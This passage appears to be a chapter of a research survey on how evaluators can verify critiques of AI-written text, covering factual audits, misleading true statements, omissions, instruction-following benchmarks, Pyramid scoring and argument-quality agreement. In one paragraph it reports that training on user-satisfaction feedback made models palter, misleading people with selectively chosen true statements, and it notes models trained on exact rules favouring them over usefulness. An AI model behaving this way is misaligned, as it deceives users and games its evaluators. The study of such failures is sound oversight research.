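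Even an accidental contradiction may not harm a story. Literary scholars distinguish plot holes that break the chain of cause and effect from those that leave it intact, and Watson's wound is the second kind. A critique that points it out would be correct, but a sensible evaluator would not mark the stories down much for it.

### An audit of objective mistakes

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 search 2,500 published AI papers for mistakes that can be checked objectively, such as incorrect formulas, miscalculations, false statements and figures that differed between the text and a table. They told it to ignore novelty, importance, experimental design choices and writing quality. They also excluded grammar and ordinary typing errors, which are checkable but rarely matter. GPT-5 then made a second pass to remove what it judged to be false alarms.

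The program reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99 per cent of papers. The researchers checked all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83 per cent). Some false alarms occurred because software had misread the page, for example by losing a square root sign. In another case, the program flagged a paper's use of the letter Z for a quantity that usually has a different symbol, although the paper had defined it. To estimate how many mistakes the program missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60 per cent of them.

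The results show that a critic restricted to objective mistakes can be right most of the time and still miss many of them. These findings apply only partly to open-ended writing, because 54 per cent of the reported mistakes were mathematical. About 31 per cent were in the text, and some of those were of a kind any editor would recognise, such as one paper's claim that a dataset contained 30 million word pairs when the real number was about 0.3 million.

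Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. One paper reported 500 steps of a calculation in the text and 1,000 in a table, which both GPT-5 and the human reviewer considered unimportant. GPT-5 and the human reviewers often disagreed about which mistakes were more serious. GPT-5 classed 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning that they might affect the results or seriously confuse a reader. The human reviewers classed 86 that way, and only 62 mistakes were in both groups. The human reviewers also disagreed with one another about which mistakes were substantive. An evaluator can therefore confirm a mistake without being able to establish how much it should lower the score. A reward that gave every confirmed mistake the same weight would penalize the mismatched step counts as much as the dataset that was a hundred times too large.

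### True statements that mislead

A text can leave the reader with a false belief even if each of its claims passes a check. Hedging can have this effect, as in an example from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025): "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." One favourable study of one customer would make this true, so a checker would rarely find it false. The error can be easier to show when there is a source to compare with the hedge. If the minutes record that the council rejected the new bridge, a summary saying that the council "may have had reservations" misreports them, and one quotation from the minutes proves it.

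A text can also mislead by putting true statements in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, illustrate this with a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A version that puts the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence. They made misleading summaries of 1,303 books and television episodes by shuffling the events in accurate ones, then tested whether checkers could tell the two kinds apart. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, scored 50.45. A small model that compared the whole summary with the source scored 64.23.

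The error in those summaries can be checked against the source, which shows which event came first. The program failed because it discarded the order of events when it split the text into claims. A critic could name two events and quote the passages that establish their order, and an evaluator could confirm the critique in a minute or two. The researchers improved on the older claim-by-claim methods by adding a separate check of the order of events.

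An implied connection is harder to check than the order of events. Suppose the council summary reads: "In March the mayor's brother bought land beside the site. In April the council voted on the bridge." Both sentences may be true and in the right order, but many readers will suspect corruption. Checking the minutes can't settle whether the passage implies corruption, because the evidence is in how readers react. If the writer states the connection openly, it can be checked like any other claim, though often with difficulty. Song and colleagues cite a sentence claiming that a championship victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without showing that one solidified the other.

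True statements probably mislead most often by leaving something out. Using true statements to mislead is called paltering, as when an adviser mentions that a fund has produced strong returns but not that it is high-risk. Liang and colleagues asked people to identify paltering, vague hedging and similar faults in AI-written answers. Their agreement was very low, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because the definition requires evaluators to judge whether the text was meant to mislead. A critique can avoid the question of motive by naming an omission that anyone can confirm, such as "The answer gives the fund's returns but leaves out the risk rating on the same page."

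Paltering, or misleading readers with selected true statements, is likely to get worse if training penalises only false statements. Liang and colleagues found that training two small models on human feedback about user satisfaction made paltering more frequent and more harmful to users' decisions. A writer model that is penalised for every contradicted claim can still please the reader with a one-sided selection of true ones.

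True statements can also mislead the evaluator. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions that they could already answer correctly. Adding a true passage that didn't apply to the question led them to a particular wrong answer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a passage that was relevant but false. A critic disputing a claim about one bridge could, for example, quote a genuine line from meeting minutes about another. The evaluator has to check that the quotation is accurate and that it applies to the disputed sentence.

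Professional fact-checkers have long had to judge the selective use of facts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a rating scale that includes "half true", for statements that are partly accurate but omit important details or take things out of context. This rating makes the complaint easier to express, but the evaluator still has to decide which details are important. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading omissions in news previews, ordinary models missed many of the misleading previews. Models that reasoned at greater length caught more of them, but also raised many more false alarms about harmless ones. An omission is easier to judge when the request specifies what the text had to include.

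## Missing content and unmet requests

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a critic can always truthfully say that something is missing. A one-page summary of eighty pages of minutes omits the apologies for absence, nearly all the speeches and most of the amendments, and no sensible reader would call each omission a fault. As with the Transitioners, an evaluator can easily confirm that something is missing, but whether it should be there depends on the reason for including it.

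Omissions also need a different kind of evidence, because a critic can't quote text that isn't there. When Saunders and colleagues collected critiques of summaries, they sometimes asked people for supporting quotations. People who called a summary inaccurate or incoherent had to highlight words in the summary, while those who said it lacked relevant information had to highlight a passage in the source. The source passage shows that the information was available, but not that the summary needed it. This problem is common, since most of the critiques their model wrote were about missing content.

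### Named, implied and important content

Content can belong in a text because the request names it, because the request implies it, or because the critic thinks it important. One request can give rise to all three cases. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) reprints a request that the organisers of a 2005 conference gave to summarising programs. The programs had to describe an industrial espionage case involving General Motors and Volkswagen, identify the charges and the people involved, report how the case ended, and include "any other relevant factors or effects of the case on the industry".

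If a request asks for a summary that states the charges and the summary omits them, an evaluator can confirm a critique of the omission by comparing the summary with the request.

Suppose the summary mentions José Ignacio López, the executive who left General Motors for Volkswagen, but not the seven colleagues who went with him. The request asks for "people", which can't mean everyone in the news articles. The evaluators need to agree on which people it means before they can use the articles to decide whether the seven belong. If they agree that it means everyone facing an accusation, for example, they can check whether the articles report accusations against the seven.

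One of the six people who summarised the articles mentioned that Europe's import quotas on Japanese cars had two years left. A critic might think this explains why Volkswagen wanted a famous cost-cutter, and call any summary without it incomplete. But the request's only guidance is the word "relevant", so that criticism is a judgement of emphasis, based on the critic's own sense of what matters in the story.

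A response can omit all the content a request named and still pass a fact-check. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes a program that was asked for a table ranking the top ten research groups in quantum networking. It wrote a detailed plan for producing such a ranking and named no groups. Every sentence of the plan could have been true, but anyone who checks it against the request can confirm within a minute that the table is missing.

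Implied content is harder, as an example from Saunders and colleagues shows. A short story describes a quiet king who does everything himself instead of giving orders. At the end, the narrator thanks "king Steve" and adds "Minecraft Steve". Steve is the best-known character in the video game Minecraft. A model asked to summarise the story's setting answered that it was a medieval kingdom and described the king and the narrator. The critique was "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." An evaluator marked this helpful, and the revised answer placed the kingdom "in the video game Minecraft".

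The request is for the setting and doesn't mention games, so this is a case of implied content. A reader who takes "setting" to mean the world where the events happen will agree with the critique that the summary should mention Minecraft. The story names Minecraft, which is publicly known to be a game, and someone who reads only the summary will picture the wrong world. Another reader may take "setting" to mean the time and place as the characters experience them. The narrator lives in a kingdom, and the lines the paper prints don't mention players or screens. For this reader, the game is where the author found the character, and a summary can leave it out, just as a summary of a new Sherlock Holmes story can give the setting as Victorian London without mentioning Conan Doyle.

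The first reading seems better to me only because most people who ask about a setting want to know what sort of world to imagine. But the "helpful" label doesn't show that the second reader made a mistake. The critic could have made the critique easier to settle by stating the reading it relied on, such as "If the setting includes the world the story takes place in, the answer should mention Minecraft." Both readers could accept that sentence and would then disagree only about what the question means.

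Many failures in longer reports seem to involve unstated requirements. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) describes a test of programs that write research reports, with separate criteria for explicit and implicit requirements. The programs failed fewer than 20 per cent of the criteria on retrieving explicitly requested facts. Failures to infer unstated requirements or to combine evidence from several documents made up 45 to 50 per cent of all failures. Most of the failures on unstated requirements involved content that the test's designers wanted but had marked as optional.

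### Requirements that a program can test

Some requests contain requirements exact enough for a program to check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls these verifiable instructions and lists 25 types, including word limits, a set number of paragraphs or bullet points, required and forbidden words, and a ban on commas. It contrasts them with "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear. The paper's test, IFEval, contains 541 requests, each with at least one verifiable instruction.

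Suppose the request for the council summary sets a limit of 200 words and asks for exactly three bullet points. A program counts 214 words and three bullets, and reports that the summary is too long. The evidence is the word count, which anyone can check.

Even checking a word limit requires deciding what counts as a word. A common method counts everything between two spaces, including formatting symbols, so a summary with 198 words and three asterisks as bullet marks counts as 201 words and exceeds a 200-word limit. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A program that checks for the exact characters would fail a response that put the sentence in bold. They therefore added a looser test, which also checks the text without its bold marks, its first line or its last line, and accepts it if any version passes. This test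 wrongly accepts a text that exceeds the word limit only because of its first line.

Careful checking can remove most such errors. For *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), researchers audited their checking programs in a pilot, and the resulting changes reversed 8 per cent of the verdicts. They then compared 19 programs with about 500 human labels. Eighteen always agreed with the labels, and the other agreed 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had also considered instructions to include an analogy or a counterargument, but dropped them because a program couldn't judge them. A request for a counterargument can be as explicit as a word limit, but somebody still has to decide whether "some may disagree" counts as one.

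Programs also can't check whether a writer followed instructions about how to do the work. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. If a request says to read all eighty pages of the minutes before summarizing them, the summary won't show whether the writer did.

Models still break many requirements that a program can check. In 2023 GPT-4 followed every verifiable instruction in 77 per cent of IFEval requests, and leading models now score close to 100 per cent. But *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) introduced 58 new types of instruction, and leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50 per cent on them, which suggests that developers had trained models on the old types. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) spread one to three requirements over a conversation and scored only the final reply.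 The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the requirements in 48 per cent of conversations, and the average was 25 per cent. The tasks were possible, because *ComplexIF* kept only those that a strong model could solve at least once in eight attempts. Newer models may do better.

The more requirements a writer is given, the less likely it is to meet them all. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve requirements at a time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all the requirements less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting them all is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. A writer that meets each requirement 90 per cent of the time will meet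 all seven only about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). A critic with a long list of exact requirements will therefore often find at least one objective flaw, even in the work of a good writer.

Vasileva also included contradictory requests, such as one to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". No text can do both, so a missing "telephone" shouldn't count against the writer. But an awkwardly worded instruction is still binding if its meaning is clear. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models produced the right number of words 49.5 per cent of the time when told to answer "using exactly" that many. The rate fell to 28.9 per cent when the instruction was to avoid any other number. Human readers agreed on what the instructions required, so the failures were just as provable with the awkward wording.

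Xu and colleagues also tested instructions about matters such as tone and audience, using other models as judges. Replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A word-counting program gives the same result each time, which makes exact requirements attractive as a source of reward, but Pyatkin and colleagues show the danger of relying on them. They describe a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. A model can follow the rule and produce a useless recipe, and models that the researchers had trained to follow exact instructions tended to put the rule first. This training raised one small model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges the general quality of answers, fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3, though the researchers describe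 the harm to other abilities as slight.

### Counting what other writers include

A word count shows whether a summary is the right length, but not whether it includes the right content. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed the Pyramid method to measure content. Several people summarise the same source. An annotator then divides their summaries into content units, each a single piece of information no longer than a clause, and weights each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. In one set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four reported that two Libyans had been accused, so that unit had a weight of 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, so that unit had a weight of 3.

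Suppose four people summarise the council minutes and their summaries contain five units between them.

| Content unit | Writers who included it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the new bridge | Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev | 4 |
| The vote was seven to four | Ann, Ben, Cara | 3 |
| The bridge would have cost £6 million | Ann, Dev | 2 |
| The council will repair the old bridge | Ben, Cara | 2 |
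| A resident spoke about flooding | Dev | 1 |

A model then writes a summary that reports the rejection, the repairs and the resident's speech. The weights of these units add up to D = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The best possible total for three units is Max = 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the pyramid score is

P = D / Max = 7/9 ≈ 0.78.

The model lost marks because it included the speech, which only one writer mentioned, and left out the vote count, which three mentioned. A critic can point this out, and an evaluator can confirm it from the table. The method also allows more than one good answer. A summary with the rejection, the vote count and the cost scores 9/9, as does one with the repairs instead of the cost.

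This formula is lenient about omissions. A summary that reports only the rejection scores 4/4, because no single unit has a higher weight. Nenkova and colleagues therefore defined a modified score, which divides D by Max, the highest total possible with the average number of units in the human summaries. Each of the four writers used three units, so Max is 9 and the one-unit summary scores 4/9, or about 0.44. In the 2005 conference, the modified score distinguished better between programs than the original and agreed better with other human ratings.

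The annotators must decide whether two differently worded phrases express the same unit, so the count still involves some judgement. At the same conference, pairs of annotators with little training compared programs' summaries with the human ones. Their agreement on which units appeared was between 0.49 and 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores agreed more closely, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.95.

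The choice of writers can matter more. One person's summary of a strike at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 when Nenkova and Passonneau weighted the units by three other summaries, but 0.52 with nine. Its omissions included President Estrada's part in ending the strike, which was a common choice in the larger group. They treated the results from nine writers as correct and counted how often using fewer writers changed the verdict on a pair of summaries. The error rate was 35 per cent with one writer, 14 per cent with four and 10 per cent with five. With four writers, the errors no longer included ranking the worse summary above the better one. Nenkova and Passonneau recommended using four or five writers.

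### Shared emphasis and correct emphasis

A pyramid shows how many writers chose to include a fact. A critic who says "three of the four writers gave the vote count, and this summary doesn't" has made a checkable claim about shared emphasis. The writers' agreement is much stronger evidence than one critic's opinion, because they made their choices without seeing the summary under review.

Agreement among the writers doesn't prove that they chose correctly. Nenkova and Passonneau didn't think there was a single correct account of what a text contains, and called the pyramid "an emergent consensus". The weights also rest on the assumption that all the writers are equally good at the task. Suppose that page 71 of the minutes commits the council to a cancellation fee of £300,000, and all four writers missed it. A summary that reports the rejection, the vote count and the fee would score (4 +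 3 + 0)/9, or 0.78, the same as the summary with the resident's speech, although taxpayers might consider it the best summary.

The weights also depend on the reader the writers had in mind. Suppose the same four people summarise the minutes again, this time for a firm that repairs bridges. All four now include the cost and the planned repairs, three include the rejection, and one includes the vote count, so the best total for three units is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. The summary with the rejection, the vote count and the cost, which had a perfect score for general readers, now scores 8/11, or 0.73. Replacing the vote count with the repairs would lower its score for general readers to 8/9, or 0.89, but raise its score for the firm to 1. Neither set of weights is wrong. A critic who complains that a summary neglects the repairs may have a different reader in mind than the writer did, and the evaluator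 can't choose between the two readers unless the request identifies one.

Requesters can prevent some of these disputes by naming the categories of content they want. If the requester had asked for "any cost to the council", leaving out the cancellation fee would have been an objective flaw, even if the requester hadn't known about the fee. But the categories have to be narrow enough to apply without further judgement. If the request is for "anything important", the evaluator still has to judge whether the fee is important.

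## Whether an argument is strong

A critic who writes "the argument is weak" may mean that a step doesn't follow, that a premise is false, that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, that the writer ignored an objection, that the point is old, or that it won't persuade anyone. An evaluator has to know which the critic means, because each claim needs different evidence.

### What "weak" can mean

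Suppose a resident's essay urges the council to reverse its vote on the bridge: "The old bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day. If it were unsafe, the council would ban lorries from it. The council has banned lorries, so the bridge is unsafe, and the town needs a new one." The conclusion is that the town needs a new bridge, and the statements supporting it are the premises.

A resident's essay claims that a ban on lorries proves a bridge is unsafe, and one critic objects that the council could have banned them to reduce noise. An evaluator can confirm from the essay alone that the resident's step is invalid, because one possible case in which the premises are true and the bridge is safe is enough. But as Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues point out in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017), most everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning that further information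 could overturn them. If the resident had written that the ban *suggests* a safety problem, the critic would have to show that noise was a likely explanation and not just a possible one, and evaluators might disagree about how likely it was.

Another critic writes that the council's own count was 6,000 vehicles a day. A false premise of this kind is a factual error, but other premises can't be checked against a record. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument against the death penalty that assumes everyone has an inalienable right to life. Because the truth of a premise is often unclear, theorists of argument tend to ask whether it is acceptable, meaning that it is rational to believe.

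An accurate traffic count can show that the town needs a bridge without showing that it needs a new one, and a careful reader can confirm this. Wachsmuth and colleagues call this a fault of relevance. They distinguish it from insufficiency, where the premises bear on the conclusion but don't give enough reason to accept it. Insufficiency is a matter of degree. Nobody should accept one day's count as proof that traffic is rising, and few would reject twenty years of counts, but competent evaluators could disagree about three years.

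A critic might also complain that the essay never considers repairing the old bridge. As with other omissions, it is hard to decide whether the resident had to discuss repairs, because a critic can always think of one more objection. Wachsmuth and colleagues adopt a rule from a textbook by Damer that writers must answer the objections they could have anticipated. Here the critic can cite the minutes, which record that the council chose repairs, so an essay asking it to reverse that decision should have discussed them.

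A critic can prove that a point is old by quoting an earlier text that makes it, though evaluators may still disagree about whether the two texts make the same point. Unoriginality matters only if the text was supposed to be original, which is normally true of a scientific paper but not of a letter to a council.

The complaint that the essay won't persuade anybody is a claim about its readers. Surveying a sample of residents before and after they read the essay could test it, but the results wouldn't predict how engineers would react. The evaluator can't check the complaint as it stands, because the answer isn't in the essay, the minutes or the public record. If the critic means only "I wasn't persuaded", that is probably true, but it describes the critic's reaction rather than the essay.

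Wachsmuth and colleagues sort the qualities of arguments into three groups. Logical quality, or cogency, requires acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well the argument persuades its intended audience. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how well it helps resolve a disagreement, including by answering objections. They left out "strength" because theorists use the word in conflicting ways. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman had asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that should. The scheme also has no category for novelty.

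### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure agreement between evaluators with a statistic that allows for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For labels such as "valid" and "invalid", these are the proportions of pairs of labels that differ. For scores on a scale, the formula can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.

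Suppose two evaluators label ten critiques and disagree about two, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.2. If between them they used "valid" and "invalid" ten times each, two labels drawn at random from the twenty would differ 53 per cent of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53, or 0.62. If they used "valid" eighteen times and "invalid" twice, random labels would differ only 19 per cent of the time, and alpha is −0.06. The evaluators agreed on eight of the ten critiques in both cases, so a low alpha can mean that one label was rare. Alphas from small samples are also unstable.

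In a trial by Wachsmuth and colleagues, seven of them scored 20 online comments, and alpha was at most 0.22 for every quality. They discussed the results and rewrote the instructions. Three of them then scored 320 posts from debate websites on 15 qualities, using a scale of 1 to 3. For the 304 posts that all three considered arguments, alpha was 0.44 for cogency, 0.45 for effectiveness, 0.50 for reasonableness and 0.51 for overall quality. These figures overstate agreement among the three, because each is for the two evaluators who agreed most.

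Evaluators agreed almost equally on the main scores for cogency, which concerns logic, and effectiveness, which concerns persuasion. Agreement differed more on the components, with an alpha of 0.44 to 0.47 for the parts of cogency and 0.26 to 0.39 for the parts of effectiveness, where emotional appeal was lowest. The evaluators may not have distinguished between the two qualities, since their scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. The three evaluators gave one post, which argued for banning plastic water bottles, effectiveness scores of 3, 1 and 2.

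The evaluators may have agreed partly because they rewarded length rather than quality. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained simple programs to predict the same scores from features of the text. A program that used only measures of length predicted overall quality scores better than programs that used vocabulary or spelling. Longer arguments may well be better, however, which would also explain this result.

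Other studies have found both higher and lower agreement. In *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), two people applied the same three-part scheme to online discussions about software, and their average kappa, a statistic similar to alpha, was 0.77. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), two people scored school essays with alphas between 0.77 and 0.95. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), agreement between experts and paid members of the public was only 0.21 on posts from debate forums, but 0.53 on posts from question-and-answer forums. Agreement depends on the evaluators, their instructions and the texts. James adds that crude instructions can produce high agreement on the wrong thing.

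### Complaints in peer reviews

All these researchers asked people to score arguments. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) asked experts to assess critiques of arguments, which is closer to what an evaluator does in critique-based oversight. They collected peer reviews of papers rejected from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They excluded accepted papers because the public versions aren't the ones the reviewers read. From 1,575 reviews, they kept those that contained certain keywords and concerned papers about language, leaving 60 reviews of 41 papers.

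The researchers did the annotation themselves and marked 168 weaknesses, meaning passages in which a reviewer disputes a claim in the paper. They left out complaints about omissions or unclear writing in general. For 120 of the weaknesses, they found at least one specific claim that the reviewer was disputing. The other 48 couldn't be tied to an explicit claim, so an evaluator would struggle to identify what to check. Even for the 120, choosing the claim was partly a matter of judgement. In a trial, annotators' selections of claims had an average overlap of 28.5, where 100 means identical selections.

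They also labelled each weakness by type, and rated from 1 to 5 how subjective it was and how much they agreed with it. Only one person labelled each weakness in the main collection, so the figures for agreement between labellers come from the trial, in which five of the researchers labelled the weaknesses in five reviews.

| What the annotators judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Is it about novelty? | 0.78 |
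| Is it about related work? | 0.52 |
| Is it about insufficient evidence? | 0.45 |
| Is it about something else? | 0.23 |
| Is it about contradictory evidence? | 0.18 |
| Is it about clarity? | 0.00 |
| How subjective is it, and is it well founded? | 0.13 and 0.18 |

The table in *CLAIMCHECK* gives agreement scores of 0.18 for subjectivity and 0.13 for whether the weakness is well founded, but the text reverses them, and it isn't certain which is correct. Both scores are close to chance, so these experts barely agreed on which criticisms were objective and which were subjective.

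The high figure for novelty shows that the annotators could recognise a complaint about novelty, which often contains the word "novel", not that they agreed on whether the paper was novel. The low figure for clarity also reflects wording, because reviewers write "it is unclear whether" when they doubt something else. For example, "it is unclear whether method X differs from method Y" is about novelty. Some annotators also disagreed about the line between evidence that is insufficient to support a claim and evidence that contradicts it.

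The trial covered only five reviews. If they were typical of the 60, they contained about 14 weaknesses, and relabeling a few could change an alpha substantially. The figures are better evidence that agreement was low than of its exact level.

Ou and colleagues also tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The models were good at recognising types of complaint. On the main collection, o1's agreement with the human label was 0.95 for novelty, but only 0.27 for whether the complaint was well founded. When the models were given a disputed claim and asked for a weakness, more than 80 per cent of their answers raised a different issue from the reviewer's. These answers weren't necessarily wrong, but the researchers found many of them generic. These models are now old, and the newer GPT-5 was usually right when Bianchi and colleagues had it search papers for objective mistakes. But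 that search excluded complaints like most of those the *CLAIMCHECK* reviewers made.

Models could also make a critique harder to check. One reviewer quoted a claim, gave its line number, and asked what evidence supported it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make the critique more specific, it wrote a request for "experiments or data" and dropped the quotation and the line number.

### Critiques of philosophical positions

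Evaluators often have no accepted way to establish whether a philosophical conclusion is true, but Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, proposed that they can still judge arguments about it. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, may agree that a particular objection to it is serious. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts about subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people rated the critiques, though Cooper alone rated almost all of them.

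The raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75 per cent likely. Refuting X lowers this to 50 per cent, a drop of a third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength measures how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. Under these rules, a critique that says only "The position does not justify its claims" should normally score zero for strength. Centrality times strength measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. The other five scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant content, whether the critique keeps to one issue, and overall quality.

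One example text claims to derive a moral conclusion from factual premises alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique objects that the second premise is really a moral claim, since it commits the reader to whatever she thinks people ought to do. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1. Although the subject is philosophical, the flaw in the first critique is about as easy to demonstrate as an invalid step. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 missed it and gave that critique 0.9.

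To compare two people's ratings of a critique, Cooper and colleagues added up the differences between their scores, with these weights:

L = 0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.05·|Δ irrelevant content| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|

Identical ratings give L = 0. One text proposes that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, and a critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. Two raters gave the critique 0.45 and 0.70 overall, 0.50 and 0.70 for centrality times strength, and 0.87 and 0.75 for correctness. Their other scores were the same, so L is 0.125 + 0.04 + 0.012, or about 0.18.

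Four raters scored the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two others scored some of them. The raters then discussed their differences in writing and in seven or eight hours of meetings. They were to change a rating only when an argument convinced them. The average of all the raters' final ratings served as the standard. The raters' initial scores differed from that average by between 0.081 and 0.127, and their final scores by between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from it by 0.169. This comparison favours the raters because their own final ratings went into the average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

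Newer and larger models generally did better, though models stronger than GPT-5 have appeared since. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this ability mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to this task. They also warn that a model could score well by recognising the style rather than judging the critique, because most of the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are strong and many of the model-written ones are weak.

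### Taste, hard questions and missing context

Disagreement about whether an argument is weak could show that its strength is a matter of taste. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) similarly argues that evaluators with different backgrounds, experiences and values will inevitably judge arguments differently, to some extent even on points of logic. But evaluators may also disagree because the question is hard, or because they misread something or lacked information. In those cases, more work should lead them to agree.

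The philosophical dataset mostly supports the second explanation. Differences in interpreting the position or the critique were the biggest source of persistent disagreement. Some of these differences came from what the raters already knew. For example, one text compares selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a baby, and a critique replies that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. The reply looks strong to a reader new to that principle and weaker to one who knows the standard objections. The raters disagreed about which reader to have in mind, which the instructions could have specified. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* similarly found disagreement over posts that used irony or rhetorical questions, where people first had to decide what the author meant.

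Careful rereading helped even without discussion. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and their average distance from the group's final mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see verdicts from the best models, but said they helped little. If her first ratings had simply expressed her taste, rereading would probably not have brought them so much closer to other people's.

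After raters discussed the critiques that had caused large disagreements, any two of them were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views of its conclusion. Some of this convergence may have come from politeness or fatigue, although raters were told to change their ratings only for good reasons. Four of the six raters were co-authors, and the researchers accept that other raters might have produced different results.

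Discussion also took more than half an hour of the raters' combined time per critique, assuming only the four main raters attended the meetings. That would be hard to sustain in a training run that needs thousands of verdicts, so many critiques that people could settle in principle will still be unsettled when they are used for the reward.

The low alphas for peer reviews fit either explanation, because Ou and colleagues didn't report whether discussion or a second reading changed the annotators' minds. An easy test would be to ask the same people to judge the same critiques again a month later. If they contradicted themselves, much of the disagreement would be noise. If they gave the same verdicts, the differences between them would be stable, though some could still come from a person misreading a critique the same way twice.

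Three large disagreements about the philosophical critiques remained after the discussion. In one, the raters kept finding each other's interpretations implausible. In another, about the housing critique, they disagreed about whether the position already accounted for the right to choose a home. The third looks most like a matter of taste. A text argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. A critic asks the reader to compare a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The raters' scores for this critique's strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83.

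The critic could have split this complaint in two. Any evaluator can confirm that only the second person is unfree under the text's definition. Whether that is a reason to reject the definition depends on the reader's intuitions about freedom, which the raters still disagreed about when the meetings ended.

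## Style, emphasis and personal preference

Suppose a council summary ends, "The councils decision hung in the air, heavy with the weight of history." One critic points out that "councils" needs an apostrophe. Another calls "hung in the air" a cliché. A third finds the sentence too solemn and would have preferred a joke. All three complaints are about style, but they need different evidence. The first critic is pointing to a broken convention, the second is predicting an effect that most skilled readers should notice, and the third is expressing a personal preference.

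### Conventions, effects and likings

A critic can settle a complaint about spelling with any dictionary, but some conventions apply only to one publisher. If a newspaper's house style treats "council" as singular, then "the council have rejected the bridge" is an objective flaw in that newspaper but acceptable in many others. A novelist may also leave the apostrophes out of a character's letters on purpose, so the critic has to judge whether the apparent error is deliberate, as with an unreliable narrator.

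Some advice sounds like a convention but isn't one. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked professional writers to edit AI-written paragraphs, and one objected to phrases such as "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do. He called this phrasing "not technically wrong it's just inelegant" and added that many writing teachers had told him to avoid it. Unless the request bans "seemed to", the evaluator has to decide whether the extra words weaken the sentence or express a doubt the writer intended.

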